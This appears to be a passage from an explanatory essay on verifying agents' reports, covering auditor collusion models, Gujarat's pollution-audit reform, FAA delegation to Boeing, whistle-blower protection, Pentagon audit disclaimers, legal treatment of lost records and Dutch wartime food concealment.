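The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay mattered. Back-checks may have helped too, since audit firms that had recently had one also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money without doing better audits, and one who faces back-checks but depends on plants for business still profits from a reputation for leniency.

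Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, and according to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that officials can't choose them either. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* lists fixed or centrally paid fees and random checks among the new rules. India's 2025 national audit rules follow only part of this model. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they assign auditors at random and ban gifts and prior ties. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

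### When the checker and the agent make a deal

Assigning auditors to managers at random makes corrupt deals harder to arrange, but an auditor and a manager can still make one after they are matched. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies this risk in a three-level hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor who gathers information, and an agent who does the work.

In Tirole's main example, a production engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker has made and tells the factory owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot secretly pay each other, the owner can simply pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives her no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to her report.

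Suppose the worker gets a bonus of 100 when the engineer reports few faults. If secret payments are possible, a careless worker can offer her anything up to 100 to overlook his mistakes. The owner could outbid him by paying her more than 100 for each report of many faults, but then the two would do better if the worker made faulty pieces on purpose and they shared her reward. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor is worthless to the owner at any wage.

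The owner can avoid this problem if he later sees something related to quality, such as how many pieces customers return. He can then tie the engineer's pay to returns, so that she also loses pay when she lets bad work through.

Such payments are usually favours rather than cash. A supervisor may overlook faults in return for cooperation or a quiet life. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and could not give trustworthy information. People who expect to deal with each other for years can return favours more easily, so Tirole sees collusion as a reason to use short assignments and outside consultants, and to move civil servants from post to post.

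A principal can also use two checkers. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares an internal auditor, who costs nothing extra but may collude with the manager, with an external one, who is expensive but honest. It finds the best arrangement may be to use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

The depot shows why. As before, a false report gains the manager 10, and if he is found out he loses that and pays a fine of 40. An internal auditor who discovers the lie can therefore save him 50 by keeping quiet. Suppose head office pays her 30 for exposing a lie, fines her 50 for covering one up, and has an external auditor recheck a share r of the reports she has passed. The external auditor always finds the truth. By keeping quiet, the two of them together gain

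50(1 − r) − 50r − 30 = 20 − 100r

This is zero when r is 20 percent, so head office can rule out a deal by rechecking slightly more than a fifth of the reports she passes. Without the reward, it would have to recheck half of them. But the reward must stay below the manager's fine of 40, or she and the manager could stage a false report and split the proceeds.

A larger fine for the manager lets head office audit less often if the auditor is honest, but may force it to check more often if she can be bribed. If the manager's fine rises from 40 to 90, the auditor's silence is worth 100 to him, and head office has to recheck 47 percent of her clean reports instead of 20 percent. Kofman and Lawarree likewise find that harsher punishment raises the bribe a manager can offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. Head office could offset this by raising the auditor's fine too, if she can pay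 it.

When a principal cannot commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even if fraud carries very stiff sanctions (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006). In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, Kessler (2004) found that more frequent audits make no difference if a corrupt auditor can hide evidence but not forge it. If she can forge it, the principal gains from both more frequent and more accurate audits.

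### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Some regulators let a company's own employees do the checking. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Since 2009, the FAA has let Boeing choose employees to do much of this work on the agency's behalf. Earlier, the FAA appointed such engineers itself, and they reported directly to it. By the late 2010s, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

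The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Certifying an airliner involves a huge number of drawings, calculations and test results, most of them routine. The engineers who understand a new system best often work for the company that designed it, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. If the representatives handle the routine items, the FAA's specialists can concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous.

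That works only if the FAA knows which items are new or dangerous, and it learns much of this from the company. The 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA certification engineers had not known about this change. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing staff wanted to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, partly because doing so might bring more scrutiny and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this approach. The committee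 also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Taking all the work back from Boeing would therefore not have guaranteed independence.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in a December 2020 law. The FAA now has to approve new representatives and assign them advisers from its own staff, and companies may not interfere with the representatives' work. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its programme to make retaliation against representatives harder, but thought it was still possible, particularly through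 decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA also took back the final inspection of individual aircraft from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing certify some of these aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This should give the FAA a useful comparison, rather like the one between Mahalanobis's two survey teams in Bengal, but it will be less reliable if workers know whose week it is. Earlier that year the FAA had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years, so delegation continued in 2026.

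### Why acting on every complaint can silence people

Employees and neighbours often know more than an auditor, and asking them costs little. But the agent may be able to punish them for talking. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal who decides how often to investigate after a complaint and how often without one. The agent can see the investigation but not who complained.

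Suppose head office inspects a depot whenever the clerk complains, and otherwise inspects only 1 percent of the time. An inspection then almost proves that she complained, so the manager can threaten to punish her if inspectors ever arrive. The threat keeps her silent, so inspections are rare and he rarely has to carry it out.

Payoffs from an illustration by Chassang and Padró i Miquel show how large this effect can be. The manager gains 5 by stealing and loses 10 if he is inspected while stealing. The clerk gains 4 from an inspection that follows her complaint and 1 from one that happens anyway. Each unit of harm he does to her reduces his own payoff by 20, for instance because he loses a good clerk or risks a lawsuit. If head office inspects after every complaint and 1 percent of the time without one, he can keep her quiet by threatening to harm her by slightly more than 4. He then loses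 about 90 if he is inspected, 10 from the inspection and about 80 from punishing her. Because that happens only 1 percent of the time, his average loss is 0.9, and he comes out about 4 ahead by stealing.

Now suppose head office inspects after half of all complaints and 5.2 percent of the time when there is no complaint. To silence her, he needs a threat of about 4.3, which he would have to carry out in 5.2 percent of cases, and he loses about 5 on average. If he lets her complain, he also loses 5 on average, because an inspection follows half the time. He gains about the same amount by stealing, so theft no longer leaves him better off.

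Inspecting some depots without complaints protects the clerk, because an inspection then doesn't prove that she complained. Ignoring some complaints lets head office keep that protection with fewer inspections of honest depots. This must feel wrong to a clerk whose complaint is ignored, and it would be hard to defend if lives were at stake. In that case, head office could follow up every complaint and inspect more depots at random. In the example, it would have to inspect a little over 10 percent of the depots without complaints.

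A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, when people's motives are unknown, the number of complaints under a single inspection policy is consistent with any amount of corruption. They mention eBay, where a study found that 99.1 percent of feedback was positive, and attribute this to users' fear of retaliatory ratings.

Head office can learn more by changing the inspection policy. It should first raise the share of inspections that happen without a complaint until people start to complain. It can then increase the inspection rates with and without a complaint by the same factor, say from 20 and 4 percent to 40 and 8 percent. An inspected manager can infer only as much as before about whether the clerk complained, so her willingness to report shouldn't change. If complaints fall, managers are probably behaving differently.

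Deniability also protects people who lie. A clerk with a grudge can accuse an honest manager and then claim the inspection was random. Head office should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to inspect, never as proof.

### Two overseers can check less than one

Adding another overseer may not improve oversight, because each may leave the work to the other. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) models legislative committees that oversee the same agency. An audit costs money, and each committee soon learns whatever the other discovers.

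Suppose a depot has a head office and an insurer, and an audit would be worth £6,000 to each but cost £10,000. Together they would gain £2,000, but neither will pay £10,000 for a benefit of £6,000, so nobody audits. If the audit cost £5,000, either would pay for it alone. If it cost £15,000, it would not be worth doing, because their combined benefit is only £12,000. Gailmard's committees want the same things from the agency, so the failure does not depend on disagreement between them.

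More reliable audits can leave overseers worse off. Suppose the truth is worth £100,000 to each of two overseers, and each audit costs £24,500 and has a 50 percent chance of success. If one overseer audits, a second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 percent. That increase is worth £25,000 to the other overseer, so both audit, and their combined gain after costs is £101,000. If the success rate rises to 60 percent, a second audit is worth only £24,000 to the overseer who would pay for it. Only one of them then audits, so the chance of learning the truth falls from 75 to 60 percent and their combined gain falls to £95,500.

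A simple remedy is to make one overseer responsible for the audit and have all the overseers share the cost. Publicity can also help, since a committee that gets credit for exposing waste has its own reason to look for it.

### A checklist for choosing a checker

Before relying on a checker, a principal can ask who controls five aspects of the checker's job. The table compares the answers for Gujarat's auditors and the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

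| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Boeing, before the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | The plant | A lottery | Boeing, under FAA oversight |
| Who pays her, and for what? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate and later for accuracy | Boeing, as her employer |
| Who decides when she moves on? | The plant, within a three-year limit | A new lottery each year | Boeing |
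| Who back-checks her work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | A small FAA office |
| Who can dismiss her? | The plant, by not rehiring her, or the regulator | The regulator | Boeing, or the FAA by withdrawing her authority |

A good answer to one question does not make up for bad answers to the rest. The old Gujarat system had compulsory rotation and a threat of dismissal by the regulator, but its reports were still mostly made up.

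Rotation also has a drawback when the work takes a long time to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a financial auditor, who has to get to know a client's books, might stay longer than a year. Head office could leave an inspector at a complicated depot for three years, as long as it sets the term in advance and the manager has no say in extending it.

The back-checkers need watching as well. Duflo and colleagues warn that they might begin to collude with the auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. A third firm hired to check them would also need checking, so head office should send its own staff to repeat a few of the back-checks.

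## Deciding what to do when a report cannot be verified

A check can show that a report is true or false, or it can fail to settle the question, as with Zhao's "undecidable" verdict. Treating an unsettled report as true rewards agents who lose their records, but treating it as false punishes honest agents whose records burned in a fire. Financial auditors have long put such cases in a separate category.

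### Audit opinions and scope limitations

An auditor who has enough evidence that the accounts are fair gives an unqualified opinion, often called a clean one. If the evidence shows that they are badly wrong, she gives an adverse opinion. If she cannot get enough evidence to decide, she issues a disclaimer, which states that she has no opinion. For problems that matter but affect only part of the accounts, there is also a qualified opinion. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, sets out the choice like this:

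| What the auditor finds | Affects part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| There isn't enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

Suppose a company has 20 depots and a fire destroys the records of one. The auditor can probably approve the accounts except for the possible effects of the missing records. If all 20 depots kept their records on one server and it failed, she would probably have to decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

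PCAOB's *AS 3105* bans phrases such as "subject to" from qualified opinions because they are not forceful enough. The qualification must also refer to the possible effects on the figures, not just to the gap in the audit. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot approve a single account in the same report, because IAASA regards that as a contradiction. She must still describe any serious errors she found.

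Auditors call a gap in the available evidence a scope limitation. It may be nobody's fault, as when a government seizes the records or the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the stock count. But managers can impose one by keeping the auditor out of the warehouse or forbidding her to write to customers, as Coster did at McKesson. If she can get adequate evidence another way, the limitation no longer applies.

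If managers impose a limitation that is likely to affect her opinion, the auditor must first ask them to remove it. If they refuse, she tells the board and looks for other evidence. If she finds too little and the possible errors could affect the accounts as a whole, she must resign, or disclaim if she cannot resign. The PCAOB likewise says auditors should ordinarily disclaim when a client significantly restricts their work. The limitation may also make the auditor more suspicious of fraud. (Readers of a redacted assessment of an AI model have a similar gap in their evidence, even if the assessor saw everything.)

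An auditor who resigns at least warns outsiders. In Ireland, an auditor who leaves has to give the regulator a reason within a month. Auditors of public bodies often have no right to resign, so they may have to issue one disclaimer after another.

### Nine disclaimers at the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense has had a full audit every year since 2018, and each has ended in a disclaimer. The ninth came on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*. The department's chief financial officer said that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had received clean opinions, up from 11 a year earlier, and that these 14 units held 56 percent of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* reports 12 clean opinions and says the department expects four more by February.

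Newspapers call this failing an audit. A failed audit does not establish that anyone stole money, as IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers After Pentagon Fails Another* rightly points out, but it doesn't rule out theft either.

*The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), a report by the department's inspector general (DoW OIG), describes the causes of the previous year's disclaimer. Auditors found 26 material weaknesses, which are faults serious enough to raise the risk of undetected errors. One of the most basic was that the department could not produce a complete list of its transactions, so the more than 1,600 auditors had no reliable list to sample from.

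The department had 297 major financial systems, many of them outdated or redundant. Staff also changed the books without documents to justify the changes. In the last two quarters of the financial year, the department's accounting adjustments came to more than $859 billion. Of the auditors' 2,485 findings, 1,911 repeated earlier ones.

Noury (2025), in *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*, reports that the department had also left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts. It could not verify that the parts existed, that its data covered all of them, or what they were worth. The auditors could therefore say that the accounts were wrong about the F-35 parts while giving no opinion on the accounts as a whole.

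The department has continued to operate throughout, since Congress can't realistically stop paying soldiers just because nobody can value the spare parts. The department spends more than $1 trillion a year, and the president has requested $1.5 trillion for the 2027 financial year, according to *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

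The audits have still been useful. Between 2019 and 2023, the department's units reported finding more than $16 billion of assets they had not been tracking. In 2019, a senior official said the audit had helped the department's supply agency fill about 59,000 overdue orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the main measures Congress has taken in response. The department must obtain a clean opinion by 31 December 2028, and a unit that does not undergo an independent audit can lose 1.5 percent of certain uncommitted funds. Units therefore have a reason to let the auditors in, since they are penalized for avoiding an audit and not for getting a bad result. Congress has also told officials to encourage the use of AI in the audits, and requires a yearly estimate of what the necessary repairs will cost.

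Until early 2026 the department was trying to fix its controls so that auditors could rely on them. It now concentrates on finding evidence for the largest balances. The Marine Corps got its first clean opinion, for 2023, largely in this way. Its auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets. Khan warns that the new approach could delay repairs to the controls by two years or more. A clean opinion in 2028 would then be good evidence about that year's accounts, but the department might have to repeat much of the work every year.

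The department's comptroller may also have trouble getting the controls fixed. The comptroller sets financial policy, but IBTimes UK reports that the GAO found no document giving the office power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow that policy.

### When missing evidence counts against the agent

Courts also have to decide what to make of missing records. They can sometimes draw an adverse inference, presuming that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt its case. The reasoning is that people seldom destroy evidence that helps them. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal Judicature about the US federal rule of that name, explains that the more intentional the destruction was, the more reliable courts consider the inference.

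A missing record is weaker evidence of a problem when records are often lost by accident. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 depots have a serious problem. Accidents destroy 1 percent of all ledgers, and 20 percent of the managers at bad depots whose ledgers survive destroy them deliberately. Head office will find about 30 ledgers missing, 9 from sound depots and 21 from bad ones, so a missing ledger raises the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 70 percent. If accidents instead destroy 10 percent of ledgers, about 118 will be missing, 28 of them from bad depots, and the chance of a problem is only about 24 percent.

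Even in the first case, about ten of the 30 managers lost their ledgers by accident. So a missing ledger, like a suspicious pattern in the figures, is a reason to send an inspector before deciding whom to blame.

American courts once disagreed about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference. Since December 2015, the federal rule has allowed one for lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss harmed the opponent but was not deliberate, the judge may order only what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The rule does not apply if the party took reasonable steps to preserve the records, or if the opponent can get the same information elsewhere. A company that loses a well-protected server in a flood should therefore not be penalized under the rule.

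The rule does not cover physical evidence. In an earlier case against General Motors, the plaintiff had destroyed the car at issue, perhaps through carelessness. A federal appeals court held that dismissing the case was justified whatever the motive, because the company could no longer examine the car and defend itself.

Requiring proof of intent protects honest agents, but it also helps dishonest ones who can make destruction look like an accident. If an audit of the ledger would cost a manager 50 and the charge for losing it is 5, he will prefer to lose it. Raising the charge to 50 would remove that incentive, but it would be harsh on a manager who lost the ledger in a flood. Head office can avoid this choice by requiring a copy of the ledger every evening. The manager then gains very little by losing the original, and head office doesn't need to charge him if a flood destroys it. A refusal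 to hand over a ledger that still exists is easier to interpret, since no accident can explain it.

### The cost of being wrong

Head office still has to act on reports that it has not verified. Suppose that accepting a false report costs it 100, because it sends spoiled cement to a builder, and rejecting a true one costs 5, because it replaces sound stock. If the chance that the report is false is p, accepting it costs 100p on average and rejecting it costs 5(1 − p). Accepting is better only if

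100p < 5(1 − p), or p < 5/105

which is about 4.8 percent. In the earlier Bayes example, 8.3 percent of reassuring reports came from depots with a problem. Accepting such a report would cost about 8.3 on average and rejecting it about 4.6, so head office should reject it, even though it is probably true. Rejecting it here means not relying on it. It doesn't mean accusing the manager of lying.

Head office can do better by paying 1 for a check that always finds the truth. It then always makes the right decision and saves about 3.6 compared with rejecting the report. At this price, the check is worth buying if the chance that the report is false is between 1 and 80 percent. Outside that range, head office is already confident enough to accept or reject the report without a check.

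If the check never raises a false alarm, it is worth running as long as it catches at least 57 percent of false reports.

The threshold depends on the two costs. If a wrong acceptance cost 20, head office could accept any report with less than a 20 percent chance of being false. The costs are often hard to estimate, but a rough estimate is better than applying the same standard to a stationery order and a bridge.

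### Responses from mild to severe

If no practical check exists, the principal can change how it uses the report or how it deals with the agent. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Main cost | Infeasible when |
|---|---|---|
| Discount the figure by past error | Unfair to an agent who has become more accurate | Nobody has checked earlier figures |
| Narrow the claim | Leaves part of the question unanswered | The decision depends on that part |
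| Require a bond or collateral | Ties up the agent's money, and he may charge for this | He has no money, or false reports never come to light |
| Reduce what the agent may decide | Slower decisions that use less local knowledge | Decisions cannot wait, or nobody else can make them |
| Take over the record-keeping | Wages and training for the principal's own staff | The principal has no staff who understand the work |
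| Replace the agent | Recruitment, and the loss of what the agent knew | No substitute exists |

The first two options are usually enough after an innocent loss of records. An agent who refuses access without a good reason may deserve one of the last three.

If past counts showed that a manager's figures were typically 5 percent too high, head office can treat his report of 1,100 sacks as about 1,048. This correction works only while his reporting habits stay the same.

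Auditors sometimes narrow a claim by reporting only on a company's balance sheet. The PCAOB doesn't treat this as a scope limitation if the auditors have full access to the information behind the balance sheet. Head office could similarly accept that the sheds held 1,050 sacks on the morning of a count, and stop trying to establish whether the manager recorded every sale in March.

A bond reduces the financial loss from accepting a false report, though it cannot make up for a death caused by bad cement. If a report has an 8.3 percent chance of being false and accepting a false one loses 100, a bond of 45 makes accepting the report slightly cheaper than rejecting it, even if the bond deters nobody. That assumes every false report is eventually discovered. If only half are, the bond has to be 90.

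Reducing the agent's authority also limits the loss. If requiring a second signature on large orders halves the cost of a false report to 50, the threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent, and head office can accept a report with an 8.3 percent chance of being false. But if managers have to wait a week for a signature, builders may buy their cement elsewhere.

If the overseer takes over the records, the agent no longer controls the ledger, but someone at the depot still has to report what happened. The Straits Times reports that, for its latest audit, the Department of Defense drew data from 61 core systems in a newer central platform to avoid relying on its antiquated ones. The Department of War announced that an independent examination had found the platform's financial controls effective. But even a well-run platform will omit spare parts that nobody has entered.

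Replacing the agent may solve little if the successor has the same reasons to misreport. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations under better rules, so head office should consider changing a manager's incentives before it dismisses him. If it does dismiss him, it should secure his ledgers first. Some agents can be replaced only in part. While Congress waits for the Department of Defense's accounts, it can replace the officials who run the department but not the armed forces.

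## Occupying powers and other superiors who relied on subordinates' figures

An occupying army can dismiss any official it likes, but it still needs people who know how to run the country. After Germany overran the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France in 1940, it had too few staff and too little money to administer them directly, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text on the Holocaust. It left most of the daily work to native civil servants, who also kept the records, so the Germans relied on them for figures on harvests, factories and inhabitants.

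### Supervising a country with 2,000 officials

The Germans called this arrangement *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration. Mazur (1997), in *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden*, defines it as leaving the native administration largely unchanged, watching what it does and generally intervening only in an emergency. In practice the Germans combined supervision with running native offices themselves. In the Netherlands they mostly supervised the local and regional offices, but they interfered more in central government than in Belgium or France.

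Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who governed the Netherlands, had 1,596 German officials in 1941 and about 2,000 a year later. The country had nearly 9 million inhabitants, or roughly 5,500 per official at first and 4,500 later. Thirteen regional commissioners watched the local authorities, the economy and public opinion, and reported back regularly. According to EHRI, there were about 4,700 German police in the Netherlands, 1,800 in Belgium and 7,400 in France, where they could also call on about 100,000 French policemen.

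An occupier can work through a country's government, its top civil servants or its local officials. *Collaboreren op niveau*, a comparison of German occupation regimes, concludes that both sides generally gain more, or suffer less, when they deal with each other at a higher level. But the higher the level, the more the country's own people handle the steps between the original record and the figure the occupier receives. A German official in The Hague who received a national harvest figure could not easily tell whether a farmer, a village office or a ministry had changed it.

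### The Dutch food office

The Dutch government began preparing its wartime food supply in 1937, under an engineer called S. L. Louwes. After the surrender in May 1940, the Dutch commander-in-chief made Louwes commissioner for food. The two of them agreed with H. M. Hirschfeld, the top civil servant for agriculture, that Louwes would run the food supply independently. His office had to find out what farmers produced, collect it, ration it, and negotiate with the Germans over how much food would leave the country.

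Historians disagree about how well Louwes controlled this organisation. L. de Jong, who wrote the standard history of the Netherlands in the war, considered it opaque and badly disciplined, and thought Louwes's office had little control over the boards that managed each product. Trienekens (1990), in *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de tweede wereldoorlog van L. de Jong*, replies that Louwes benefited from the opacity. He had put people he trusted in nearly all the important posts, so he could control almost everything through them and nobody else could take the organisation over. He also used the product boards to win back some power from the Dutch National Socialist who had become director-general of agriculture, which would have been much harder if the structure had been clear.

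A chaotic office and a deliberately confusing one can look the same from outside, so the opacity alone can't settle the argument. De Jong took his view from Hirschfeld and one of Hirschfeld's subordinates, neither of whom ran the food office. Trienekens seems more likely to be right, because rations remained adequate until September 1944, which would have been difficult if Louwes had not known roughly what his boards were doing.

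Farmers also had to deal with a central inspection service. According to Trienekens, its inspectors caught almost nobody except the very largest offenders, and were expert at letting farmers know how much they could hold back. In Tirole's model of a principal, a supervisor and a worker, the worker has to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. Here farmers didn't need to bribe the inspectors, because the inspectors' own chief was content for them to overlook what farmers held back.

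*'Die koren onthoudt, wordt gevloekt onder het volk...'* (Klemann, 2000) explains why Louwes had to keep concealment from growing too large or too small. Rations gave the average person about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and people had shown early in the occupation that they could find the other 400 they needed on their own. If farmers had declared more, Dutch rations might have risen above German ones, and Germany would have demanded the difference. If they had declared much less, everyone would have had to buy on the black market, and rationing would have collapsed. So the ministry, which knew about the hidden produce, intervened only when concealment threatened to grow too large.

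### How much the farmers held back

Until the Dutch famine of 1944–45, known as the Hunger Winter, about a fifth of farm output by food value went into illegal channels. Klemann also gives yearly estimates by market value, at 1939 prices, which are higher because farmers at first sold mainly expensive products illegally.

| Year | Arable crops | Livestock | Fruit and vegetables | All farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
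| 1940 | −5% | 5% | not counted | 3% |
| 1941 | −2% | 16% | not counted | 15% |
| 1942 | 12% | 31% | 33% | 25% |
| 1943 | 13% | 28% | 40% | 27% |
| 1944 | 42% | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| 1945 | 42% | 32% | 13% | 29% |
| 1946 | 6% | 28% | 19% | 21% |
| 1947 | 6% | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| 1948 | −9% | 11% | 37% | 13% |

Growers could still legally sell fruit and vegetables privately until 1941, so the totals for the first two years leave those sales out.

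Nobody recorded the hidden produce, so Klemann had to estimate it. Buyst and Lefebvre (2004) describe his method in *De Nederlandse economie tijdens de Tweede Wereldoorlog bekeken vanuit een Vlaams/Belgisch perspectief*. Before each harvest, agricultural experts around the country judged the condition of the crops, and the ministry turned their opinions into a score. Klemann compared the pre-war scores with the reliable figures for the harvests that followed, then used that comparison to estimate the real wartime harvests from the wartime scores.

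Suppose a score of 70 usually meant 3 tonnes of wheat per hectare before the war. If the score was 70 again in 1943 but farmers declared only 2.6 tonnes, they had probably hidden 0.4 tonnes, or 13 percent. This assumes a given score still meant the same harvest. If experts allowed too little for the wartime shortage of fertiliser, for example, the method would overstate what farmers hid.

The negative figures in the table give some idea of the error, since farmers can't hide a negative amount. The arable estimate for 1948 is minus 9 percent. An error of that size could account for most of the arable figures for 1942 and 1943, but not for the 42 percent in 1944.

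Buyst and Lefebvre consider the method probably the only one possible, but they list several weak points in the book that Klemann later based on it. For 1945, Klemann had scores only for grassland. He extended them to other crops and got a clandestine share of 54 percent, a figure he himself doubted. He had no numerical scores for fruit and vegetables, so he borrowed productivity figures from arable farming. For fish, he assumed the same clandestine share as for livestock. They also want him to test how much the results change under other assumptions, and they suspect that his account of the food supply is too optimistic.

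Klemann's *Repliek op Buyst en Lefebvre* (2004) concedes that the estimates for fish and for fruit and vegetables are rough, but argues that this hardly matters because in 1938 fish made up 1.3 percent of food production, and fruit and vegetables 10 percent of farm output. This defence is convincing for fish but less so for fruit and vegetables, which account for nearly half the clandestine output in his estimate for 1943. Still, leaving out fruit and vegetables lowers that year's clandestine share only from 27 to about 22 percent.

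Klemann responds to the charge that his account is too rosy by arguing that the country could produce enough calories and still eat badly. Farmers had ploughed up grassland and slaughtered most of their pigs and poultry. He estimates that arable output rose 43 percent while livestock output fell 49 percent, so people had plenty of potatoes but missed their meat and eggs.

A small wartime survey in The Hague supports the view that people ate much more than their rations. Trienekens reports that participants consumed an average of 3,090 kilocalories a day. Some of the extra food was legal, such as unrationed vegetables and meals in factory canteens, so the survey can't confirm the size of the black market. Trienekens's work also can't fully confirm Klemann's, because Klemann based many of his calculations on it.

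The false figures also misled historians. De Jong estimated that Germany took around 15 percent of Dutch food. Trienekens objects that De Jong combined the large surpluses exported in the first year with the small exports later, and divided the total by production figures that were far too low. If a farm sends 7 of its 100 tonnes abroad but declares only 75, the exported share appears to be 9 percent instead of 7. Trienekens puts net exports, including what German troops ate in the Netherlands, at 4.7 percent of the available calories in 1942–43 and 3.3 percent the year after.

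### What the Germans knew and tried

The Germans knew they could not trust Louwes. According to De Jong, they saw him as the central figure among Dutch officials inclined to resist, and called him "der legale Leiter der Illegalen", the legal leader of the illegals. Some of the concealment was obvious. When farmers reduced their herds in 1941, nearly a million pigs disappeared, and Louwes had to explain this to the Germans, who wanted the meat. The Dutch National Socialists campaigned against him repeatedly. He even asked for the underground press to criticise him, because its praise would have hurt his standing with the Germans.

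Germany wanted to agree in advance on a fixed quantity of Dutch vegetables, but the two sides compromised on a proportional share at an attractive price. This gave the Dutch more reason to hide produce. If growers had 100 crates and half of those auctioned went to Germany, keeping 20 away from the auction would save 10 from export. Under a fixed quota of 50 crates, hiding 20 would save none.

In 1941 German purchases pushed auction prices up by 50 to 100 percent, but growers could still get more for cauliflower or beans by selling privately. Private sales reached 51 percent of output that year, up from 20 to 25 percent before the war. Louwes's office did not mind at first, because fewer vegetables at auction meant fewer exports, but it made auctions compulsory once some city shops began to run short. Private sales fell to 33 percent in 1942, then rose to 55 percent by 1944. In the spring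 of 1942, inspectors checked every fruit and vegetable wholesaler in The Hague and found all of them breaking the rules.

The Germans could perhaps have worked out the size of the shortfall without visiting a farm. The crop scores that Klemann used already existed during the war, so a German official with access to them and to the pre-war harvest figures could have made a similar comparison. But collecting the hidden food would have taken far more people than Seyss-Inquart had. Germany mainly wanted factory goods and workers from the Netherlands, and largely left food production to the Dutch. The Germans were probably sensible to tolerate an untrustworthy official who kept the factory workers fed, because replacing him might have hurt them more than losing the pork did.

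Industrial firms also had reasons to conceal their output. Klemann (1999), in *'Belangrijke gebeurtenissen vonden niet plaats...'*, cites a 1944 ministry note that most employers were reluctant to supply data about their businesses. Yet illegal production was more limited in industry than in farming. Dutch offices had counted most stocks of raw materials before the invasion, when firms had less reason to lie, and the country produced few raw materials of its own. A manufacturer who used registered cotton therefore had to account for the cloth, but a farmer could hide a newborn piglet because nobody had a record of it. The stock lists still had gaps, for instance because painters often mixed their own paint.

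### Food for occupied Japan

The United States faced a similar question about harvests after it occupied Japan in 1945, because it governed through the Japanese ministries, which got their crop figures from the villages. According to the US State Department's *Supply of Food for Civilian Relief in Japan* (1946), the Americans would send food only to supplement local supplies, and only as far as necessary to prevent disease or unrest that would endanger the occupying troops or permanently obstruct the aims of the occupation. The Japanese government could therefore receive less imported food if it reported a bigger harvest. Farmers also had a reason to report smaller harvests, because they had to sell part of their rice to the state at low official prices.

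The Japanese government asked for far more food than it got. The usual figures are 4.5 million tons requested and about 700,000 delivered, but they are weak evidence because they go back to the recollections of Shigeru Yoshida, who became prime minister in 1946. Even if they are right, the gap doesn't measure how much anyone lied, because the 1945 harvest was very poor and a ministry with bad records could have honestly overestimated the need. The absence of mass starvation doesn't prove that the official supply was sufficient either, since many city people survived by trading their belongings for black-market food.

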